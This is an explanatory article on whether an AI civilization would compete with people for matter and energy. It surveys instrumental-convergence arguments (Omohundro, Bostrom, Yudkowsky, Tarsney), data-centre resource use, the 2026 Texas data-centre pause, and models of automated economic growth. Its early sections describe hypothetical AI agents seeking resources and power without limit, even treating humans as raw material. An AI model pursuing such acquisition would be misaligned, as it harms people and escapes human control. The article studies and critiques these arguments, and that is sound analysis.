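# Would an AI civilization use more matter and energy than humanity, and would it need the same things people need?

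## The argument and the quantities it depends on

The resource argument about advanced AI is that machines, like people, need matter and energy, that a more advanced machine civilization would use more of both, and that it would therefore probably come into conflict with people. A machine civilization here means AI systems and the industry that builds, powers and repairs them, which together can keep running without human labour. None exists in 2026, because people still mine the ore and staff the power stations and chip factories.

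Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Machines and people both need matter and energy.
2. The more advanced a machine civilization becomes, the larger its throughput, meaning the matter (in tonnes a year) and energy (in watts) that it takes in, uses and discards.
3. What machines need overlaps with what people need.
4. Therefore conflict between them is likely.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The safest claim is that machines need matter and energy. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) work out the physical resources, including energy and time, that computation requires in electronic computers, living things and black holes. But a resource can be necessary without being scarce, as with air, which everyone needs and hardly anyone fights over.

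An AI civilization could become more capable without using more matter and energy if its efficiency improved as fast as its activity grew, or if its goals were modest. It could also use far more than humanity without affecting people. An industry running on sunlight that now passes between the planets could use thousands of times humanity's power without taking any that people use. Where needs overlap, the parties may still share, trade or follow rules, as farms and towns along one river mostly do. But machines can cause a dispute even when their total use is small. A few that depend on one town's water can start one long before machines use more matter and energy than humanity.

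### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives". He defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He reasoned that a system that improves itself will come to act roughly like a rational economic agent, and that such an agent can usually get more of whatever it values if it has more resources.

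The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and an agent that wants to make paperclips could both use more computers, power and metal.

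Bostrom rejects the objection that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with enough hardware to run its own mind. He argues that mature technology would let it use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backups and defences, and that such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". Getting more resources also becomes easier, since a single successful self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep checking its count, provided that it gave up nothing it valued to do so.

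Most of the resources in this picture lie far from the Earth, so it gives much stronger support to the claim that throughput would grow than to the claim that machines would need what people need. Bostrom connects the two claims in his conclusion. He warns that an agent calculating pi would in many situations have reason to acquire resources without limit, and adds in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". He also names exceptions. An agent that can't gather resources easily may find it not worth the effort, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

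The best-known version of the argument is a sentence by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He later gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements and challenged him to say which he denied, which Caplan (2016) printed with his replies. In the list, Yudkowsky restated the point about atoms in terms of opportunity cost, the value of a thing in its best alternative use. In this version, an AI that makes paperclips gives something up by leaving people alive. This wording is more careful, because what the AI gives up can be large or small. If leaving people alone reduced a machine civilization's output by a billionth, a slight reason to do so might outweigh the loss.

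Researchers dispute how much the idea of convergence can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by assuming that an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals. Tarsney represents those goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and draws the function at random with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with such random goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Power, which includes command of resources, meets this condition to varying degrees under several definitions. Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, whether a copper mine or a solar farm makes an agent more powerful can depend on what the agent wants to do, and then an observer who does not know its goals cannot predict its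 choice. Convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Tarsney says that the argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that designers cannot be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it, and that a superhuman agent that values power is a danger to humanity. Other philosophers doubt the tendency itself. Gallow accepts some convergent goals but not power-seeking, and Thorstad finds that the existing theorems do not show what they are claimed to show. Tarsney himself calls the theorems' assumptions fairly specific, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in whose model an agent strips the resources from a region it is indifferent to.

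The theory is also difficult to apply to a civilization because it describes a single agent with a goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the presence of other agents creates exceptions to the theory. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with it more readily. They also report Eric Drexler's view that a highly capable AI need not be an agent pursuing a goal. A machine civilization might contain many agents with different goals and much machinery with no goals. Its growth could then come from competition or reinvestment, without any one agent having chosen it.

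### Energy, matter and the Kardashev scale

Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules per second. A civilization uses up energy's capacity to do work, although the total amount of energy stays the same. Sunlight and fuel have this capacity, but it is gone once their energy has become heat at the temperature of the surroundings. The resource that matters is therefore usable energy, which physicists call free energy. The Earth sends back into space almost exactly as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but the energy arrives as sunlight and leaves as low-grade heat, and nearly everything that lives or runs on the planet depends on that difference. Matter is similar in that a discarded chip contains the same atoms as a new one, but mixed in a way that takes energy to sort out.

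The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so this is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), often rounded to 20, or about 2.3 kilowatts per person. This is primary energy, which counts the energy in fuel before it is burned. Fossil fuels supply 86% of the total, and combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of their energy, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). Subtracting that loss leaves about 8 TW. A machine industry running on solar electricity could therefore match the work humanity gets from its energy while using less than half as much as humanity's primary energy supply, so comparisons between the two need to state whether they count human energy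 use before or after combustion losses.

By the United Nations' accounting, people extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of matter a year, or about 12 tonnes a person, including crops, timber, fuels, ores, sand and gravel. A human body runs on about 100 watts, supplied as food, and all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). People already use some 24 times as much power outside their bodies as inside them, so humanity is itself a civilization whose consumption has grown far beyond its biological needs.

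In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the power they command: a planet's supply for Type I, a star's for Type II and a galaxy's for Type III. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later supplied a formula for the values in between,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. It places Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶. For humanity P is 1.9 × 10¹³, the logarithm of which is 13.28, and K comes out at 0.73.

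| | Power (watts) | Multiple of today's energy supply | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.73 |
| Type I in Sagan's formula | 10¹⁶ | 530 | 1.00 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000 | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 20 trillion | 2.06 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the step from 0.73 to 1 is a 530-fold increase. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7% a year, that increase would take about 370 years. The last two rows matter most for the question of conflict. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and no one uses the rest.

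The Kardashev scale measures only the power a civilization uses. A civilization that learned to do twice as much with the same power would not move up the scale. Sagan rated the information a civilization holds separately, using letters. Saying that an advanced civilization must rank high on the scale assumes the second premise, so the scale cannot serve as evidence for it.

### More in total, more per thought, more of the same things

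Discussions of AI and resources often confuse three claims: that machines would use more in total, more for each unit of thought, and more of the same things people use. The total power used for computing is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, and a forecast of one of these does not determine the other. If engineers cut the energy per operation to a tenth and the number of operations per second rises a hundredfold, total power use still grows tenfold.

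The human economy has used more energy even as it has become more efficient. Since the *Statistical Review* first appeared (the 2026 edition is the 75th), world energy use has risen sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Each unit of output now takes less than half the energy it once did. These figures do not prove that machines would follow the same path, since population growth and people's rising wants drove much of the increase.

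The literature on AI drives also describes both thrift and acquisition. Omohundro (2007) lists efficiency and resource acquisition as separate drives, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that autonomous systems will try to get the most use out of every joule and atom. Such a system would waste less than people do, but it might still seek more resources because it could do more with each joule.

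Machines might one day use far less energy per thought than they do now, down to physical limits such as the Landauer limit on erasing information. But even at the efficiency of a human brain, thinking takes little power compared with an industrial economy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and all human brains together use about 160 GW, less than 1% of the world's energy supply. Machines as efficient as brains could do the equivalent of all human thinking with the same power. To use more than humanity's 19 TW, a machine civilization would have to think vastly more than people do, think much less efficiently, or use most of its power for something else, such as smelting, manufacturing and transport.

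Even a correct estimate of total use doesn't specify which resources are used or where they come from. Machines need electricity, copper and somewhere to put their heat, but they don't need bread or oxygen to breathe. Drawing ten terawatts from the grids that heat people's homes would have very different consequences for people than collecting ten terawatts in an orbit near Mercury.

### How needs overlap

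Machines and people compete most directly when they draw on the same supply. A kilowatt-hour that runs a computer cannot also run a refrigerator, and copper in a transformer is not available for house wiring. How much they conflict depends on how fast the supply can grow and whether either side can switch to a substitute. The first sign is usually a higher price.

An AI civilization and humanity can also need the same place. Solar panels that power a factory may stand on land where someone grew wheat, even though the factory needs neither wheat nor soil. More energy elsewhere does not give the farmer the field back. But it helps if the machines can go somewhere else that is nearly as good, and machines that tolerate vacuum and cold have more such places than people do.

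The remaining kind of overlap is spoiled conditions, in which one side's use of a resource ruins something else the other side needs. A machine industry could leave every farm and power line in human hands and still warm the air or foul the water beyond what people can survive. Prices don't restrain this damage as they restrain a buyer of copper, because a livable temperature is not for sale and an industry can spoil it without outbidding anyone. People are also much easier to harm in this way than you would expect from the energy figures. Their bodies need only 800 GW, but they need it as food, which takes farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of climates to grow.

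## Data centres in 2024–2026: what AI already takes from the same supplies as people

Some of the industry that a machine civilization would depend on already exists. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need, and companies now build the largest ones to train and run AI models. Data centres buy electricity from the grids that serve homes, and their builders order turbines, cable and memory chips from factories that also supply everyone else. They are the only case so far where anyone can measure how machines' needs overlap with people's.

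### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that use rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025 and expects about 950 TWh in 2030, close to the 945 TWh forecast in the agency's earlier *Energy demand from AI*. Investment boomed between the two forecasts, but shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment kept the agency from raising its 2030 figure by much. It sees more room for use to exceed its forecast after 2030.

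| | Data centres (TWh) | Average power (GW) | Share of world electricity | AI-focused centres, rough estimate (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 47 | 1.5% | 80–110 |
| 2025 | 485 | 55 | 1.7% | 120–165 |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 | 108 | 3% | 360–490 |

Data centres used an average of 55 GW in 2025, calculated by dividing the year's energy use by its 8,760 hours. That is about 0.3% of the world's energy supply of 19 TW, or 0.7% of the 8 TW left after combustion losses. It is also about a third of the power that all human brains run on, and is projected to reach two-thirds in 2030.

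Much of this electricity is not used for AI, since data centres also store photographs, process payments and stream films. The IEA tracks AI-focused centres separately and found that their use grew 50% in 2025, which allows a rough estimate of their share. If they used A terawatt-hours in 2024 and the rest of the sector grew 9% the next year, then 1.5A + 1.09(415 − A) = 485, so A is about 80 and their use in 2025 about 120 TWh. The 9% is the yearly growth that the IEA projected for conventional servers, according to Sustainability Online's *Data centres to account for 3% of global electricity consumption by 2030*. If the rest of the sector grew 5% instead, AI-focused centres used about 165 TWh in 2025. They therefore used perhaps a quarter to a third of the total, and the agency expects their use to triple by 2030. Writers often don't separate AI from other uses. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026),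 in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, attribute the whole 1.5% to AI before projecting its growth towards the planet's physical limits.

### Why total use rises while each task takes less

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused centres rose by half in 2025. If the energy per task fell to a tenth over that year, these centres did the equivalent of about fifteen times as many of the same tasks.

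Some of that increase is a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes each use cheaper and total use rises as a result. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this for coal in 1865. Better steam engines burned less coal for a given job, so steam power became worth using for many more jobs, and Britain burned more coal than before.

Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers total energy use depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower cost. Suppose the cost of a task is proportional to the energy e it takes, and the number of tasks people order is proportional to e^(−η), where η is the elasticity of demand. Total energy, which is the number of tasks times e, is then proportional to e^(1−η). With η at 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts total energy to about a third. With η at 1 the total stays the same, and above 1 it rises. An elasticity of about 1.18 would turn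 a tenfold gain into the 50% increase of 2025.

That figure probably overstates the rebound, because AI systems also gained new abilities. Generating video, reasoning at length before answering, and carrying out many steps independently as an agent can each take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. People would have requested some of this new work even if the old tasks had not become cheaper.

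The record of these years supports the claim that more capable systems use more in total, but only as a description of how people have used them. A company content with the AI of 2023 could now run it on a small fraction of the electricity. Total use grew because buyers responded to the efficiency gains by running more tasks and more demanding ones, and that kind of demand can reach a limit. For example, a household that replaces its refrigerator with a more efficient one mostly saves electricity. Demand for AI shows no sign of reaching such a limit, but a few years of very fast investment are weak evidence about what would happen afterwards. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned 75% more for 2026. The IEA warns that the growth of data centres is sensitive to investors' expectations, so a fall in share prices could slow it without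 making the systems any less capable.

AI could change energy demand more through its effect on the rest of the economy than through the electricity it uses directly. The agency estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. At today's supply of about 600 exajoules, that is about 6 to 24 exajoules, compared with 3.4 exajoules (950 TWh) projected for data centres in 2030. The agency also estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035 if industry adopted them widely. The net result could be an increase or a decrease, and the agency expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than either effect.

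### What data centres and people both need

One 100-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Nearly half of US data centre capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA, so an industry that uses under 2% of the world's electricity can dominate demand on a local grid.

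Data centres can raise or lower household bills, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so where power stations and lines have room to spare, a large, steady customer spreads that cost over more sales and can lower everyone's price. Where supply is tight, meeting the new demand requires more power stations and lines, which can raise bills. Data centres add to that risk because they often request more capacity than they need at first and install servers gradually. If a utility builds for 1,000 megawatts and the servers draw 500, other customers may pay for part of the unused half. Regulators can prevent this by making the data centre pay for the capacity it reserved.

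**Cooling water.** Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. According to the IEA, a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove that heat. Each litre carries off about 2.4 megajoules, so a data centre cooled entirely this way uses about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt centre would use about 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what 12,000 Americans use at home.

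Even if every data centre in the world had removed all its heat by evaporating water in 2025, together they would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometres, less than 0.02% of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Water is therefore a local problem, most serious where a town and a data centre share an aquifer in a dry region. Operators can avoid most of this use by cooling with air or sealed loops of liquid, although this usually takes more electricity. Power stations use water too, so a data centre that evaporates none itself may still add to demand elsewhere.

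**Land.** The company Tract plans a campus of about 3,000 acres (12 square kilometres) and more than 4 GW in Caldwell County, Texas, according to Collins in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits*. The power supply can take far more land than the buildings. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so running that campus on solar power alone would take about 400 square kilometres of panels. In Northern Virginia, Amazon dropped plans for four data centres after a public outcry, and the land will be used for housing instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Data centres can move more easily than towns or farms, and some companies have proposed putting them in orbit.

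**Copper.** By a rough calculation, data centres compete only slightly with other users for copper for now. Industry estimates run to around 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Adding 20 GW a year, enough for the growth the IEA projects, would take 600,000 tonnes annually, about 2% of the refined copper the world uses. Copper also goes into house wiring, motors and electric cars. New power lines and transformers would add to the figure, but aluminium can replace copper in many cables, and a scrapped data centre still contains nearly all its copper.

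In much of the United States, the supply of gas turbines limits new gas power more than the supply of gas does. Few factories make the turbines, and orders rose 70% in 2025. A utility that wants to replace an old coal plant has to compete for them with data-centre developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection. Developers who generate on site also need more equipment than the grid would need to serve them, because they have no neighbouring power stations to fall back on. The IEA calculates that they must install 30% to 70% more capacity than their computers demand. It expects on-site gas plants to supply between 15 and 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

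These plants can also harm people who don't compete with them for supplies. A family living beside the turbines breathes their exhaust even if it doesn't use the same fuel or grid. The agency expects carbon dioxide emissions associated with data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, around 2% of the global power sector's emissions at that time.

**Memory chips.** AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. The companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, partly on the same production lines, so a silicon wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Ordinary memory also became much more expensive from late 2025, and makers of phones and computers passed some of the cost on to customers.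 Buyers are short of factory capacity rather than silicon, which is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. A new memory factory takes years to build.

### The Texas pause of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the grid and to let none proceed until the audits were finished. Texas had 335 data centres in operation and at least 248 more planned (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Only Virginia had a larger data centre market.

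The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had designed its procedure for a queue of 40 to 50 large projects. It received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects with requests totalling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

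Most of those projects will never be built. The data centres' share of the queue, about 427 GW, is nearly eight times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that regulators and people in the industry suspected much of it was speculative. To screen out weak projects, ERCOT required developers in its first group of about 300 to prove that they controlled a site and to put up $50,000 per megawatt. Britain has a similar list of 140 proposed schemes that could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Speculative requests still cause trouble, because planners can't tell which power stations and lines to build.

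The developers wanted grid power soon. Some residents feared higher bills or power cuts, and others feared for the water supply in a state prone to drought. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher in Burnet County, did not want a high-voltage line to cross his family's land. He told a House committee that he had voted Republican all his life and was about to vote for a Democrat. In a June poll, 56% of Texans, and 62% of those in rural areas, opposed building data centres in their own communities.

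Officials also had little information about how much water and electricity data centres used. The state had surveyed operators in April, but only 28 companies had answered by late August. In June, Abbott had told regulators to make data centres pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). The August order also required information on each project's expected power and water use, cooling method, tax breaks and owners.

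The pause was narrower than its publicity suggested. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), it stopped final approvals only for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen projects that had completed every other step had to wait. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 megawatts, about 8% of the grid's record. Other large customers, such as factories, could still connect, and so could data centres between 25 and 75 megawatts. In April ERCOT had counted 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines in that range, with a combined demand of 8,766 megawatts. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was not a moratorium on data-centre development.

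On 14 September Abbott also ordered the state's water agency to audit data centres' consumption, and on 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting With State* (2026). In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The commission then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

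On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data-centre approvals frozen until the legislature passed new protections. Her campaign centred on living costs and public schools, according to CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026), so the result was not a vote on data centres alone. Later that month, the environmental commission resumed issuing permits after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first reported was an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans at Starbase, its company town on the Gulf coast, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott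 pause*. Developers hurried to get approvals before Hinojosa took office in January.

ERCOT had separately paused large connections until it could check each project's eligibility, with a report due on 10 December. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 would let the public see their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT responded by offering to publish each project's county instead of its exact location. Meanwhile, state lawmakers had filed several bills to restrict data centres.

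Everyone in this dispute was a person or an organisation run by people. People own the machines, decide what they compute and profit from them, and the state could stop a project by refusing it a connection. Neighbours who could not have outbid a technology company for electricity could still vote against the governor who had invited it. The Texas case is good evidence that machines and people already need the same things, but it gives little guidance about machines that no owner controls and that need no one's approval.

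Even human developers can avoid some of these controls. Some in Texas now build their own gas-fired power plants to depend less on ERCOT, or not at all. They still need an air-pollution permit and have to buy their turbines from the same few factories as everyone else.

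## An automated economy that builds more of itself

The factories that make gas turbines for data centres need human workers. In an automated economy, machines would do all the work, including making more machines, so a turbine factory's workers would be manufactured like the rest of its equipment. Growth would then depend on the doubling time, which is how long the economy's physical capital (its mines, power plants, factories and robots) takes to produce as much again. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, the world's energy supply doubles in about 41 years, while recent estimates of the doubling time for an automated economy are around one year.

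Labour limits growth today because a second factory needs a second workforce, and workers can't be manufactured as machines can. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, since machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether growth could become about ten times faster, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

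### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), offered as a rough research note, describes how such growth could begin. They expect AI to automate office work first, because it is done entirely on computers and leaves plenty of data to learn from. People would keep doing physical jobs while AI watched through cameras and microphones and told them how to do the work better. In a second stage, robots would replace these workers and build more robots. In a third, machines working at the scale of atoms would build almost anything that physics allows.

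One estimate is that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and people who lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, rounded to about 10.

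That looks high, because some firms have advantages that better instructions can't provide, such as a good location or the power to charge more. Damon Binder, whose work on this question is described below, uses US data showing that a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines.

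For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth, or 1.4 years with compounding if new capital went to work at once. Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to make up for the cost of replacing human workers, and better management by AI to shorten the time further.

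The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace could do work worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But $100,000 covers only a share of the factory that makes the robot, and a robot population that doubled every few months would constantly need new factories. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one. The authors put less weight on this method, and at the end of their appendix they describe the likely initial doubling time more loosely, as a few years.

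Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. One analysis, based on other industries, projects that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. It uses animals as a guide to the upper limit on the growth rate, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It also calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each, or about 12,000 per living person. Those robots would use 10¹⁶ watts, enough for Type I on the Kardashev scale.

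### Growth rates from input-output tables

Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its estimates on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers buy the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

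The tables Binder uses are for 2017 and cover 398 sectors. He combines them with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If no one consumes anything, all output must go into making other goods, replacing worn-out capital or adding new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods used up in production, D gives the capital that wears out in a year, and B gives the capital that must be in place. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that sustains it.

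An economy with only two industries shows how the inputs determine the growth rate. Suppose that power plants and machine factories both consist entirely of machines, and that all the energy goes to the factories. Making 100 machines a year takes 50 machines in the factories and another 75 in the power plants that supply them. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The 125 machines therefore make 100 a year, of which 12.5 are replacements and 87.5 are additions, and the stock grows at a rate of 87.5/125, or 0.7 a year. In general,

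g = 1 / (m + e) − d,

where m and e are the numbers of machines needed in factories and in power plants to make one machine a year, and d is the share that wears out. With m = 0.5, e = 0.75 and d = 0.1, g is 0.7. If every new machine goes to work at once, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year.

If power plants needed twice as many machines for the same energy, growth would fall to 0.4 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years. If energy required no machines, the stock would double in about four and a half months. If people took half of the 87.5 additional machines for their own purposes, the doubling time would be two years.

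Part 1 of the series does the same calculation for the whole US economy. Binder keeps today's production methods and replaces human workers with robots and computing. The table shows his results for plants that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it and adds another.

| | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
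| Robots and computing replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy take twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time to finish | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Robots are so cheap in this model that even a large error in their price would not change the doubling time much. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18.

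Slow construction looks like a more serious objection, because it would reduce growth in an economy that doubles every year. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. In the table, capital for buildings becomes useful after an average of six months. Raising that delay to two years, with no delay for equipment, would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, but the economy would still double every 17 months.

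Average figures may hide a narrower bottleneck. The tables group simple chips with the most advanced ones, which are made in some of the world's most complicated factories. Binder doubts that chips would hold back the rest of the economy, because they are a small part of the capital it needs, but he says he has not studied the question in detail. Data centres already face shortages of memory chips and gas turbines, which show that a small industry can delay a much larger one for several years.

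### Faster methods and the energy bottleneck

Binder thinks it is cautious to assume today's production methods, because companies chose them while labour was expensive. In Part 3 he removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human staff need. He also lets factories build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Cheap labour also makes older methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel. Together these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the one in Part 1, because it combines several uncertain adjustments and compares goods made 70 years apart.

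Energy sets the tightest limit on growth. In Part 4, Binder calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need. In an electrified economy with present-day solar farms, power generation takes 1.6 years, while iron and steel take less than three weeks. So an economy running on solar power would need almost a year and a half to double. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

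Binder then designs a solar power system for fast growth. Its panels are thin plastic films that lie on the ground and last about a year. In about ten days, the system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, could produce as much energy as it took to build. Once he includes the factories and supply-chain delays, the shortest possible doubling time for energy production is between ten days and a month. Robots or chips might well take longer to double. The design also relies on solar cells that no one yet makes in large quantities.

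### How soon machines could use more than people

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at these rates immediately. In Part 1's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output and construction about 20%, compared with 1% and 5% in the United States today. Part 2 models the transition from today's economy to that one, assuming people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy takes about four years to double, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, and then about two years to double again.

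If people's energy use stays constant and all the additional energy goes to building more machines, machines would use as much energy as the whole present economy by the time total energy use first doubles. On Binder's figures, that would happen about four years after full automation, without any new technology.

Going from today's 20 TW to 200 TW takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, and going to 2,000 TW takes 6.6.

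| Doubling time | Assumption | Years to 200 TW | Years to 2,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Methods redesigned for machines (Part 3) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | Today's methods, nearly all output reinvested | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 months | Half of output reinvested | 5.5 | 11 |
| 41 years | Energy supply grows as it did in 2025 | 137 | 273 |

These times leave out the slow start. If the first two doublings took six years in total and the rest took 20 months each, the world's energy use would reach 200 TW after about eight years and 2,000 TW after about fourteen. Along the way, the heat from using so much energy would also become a limit on growth.

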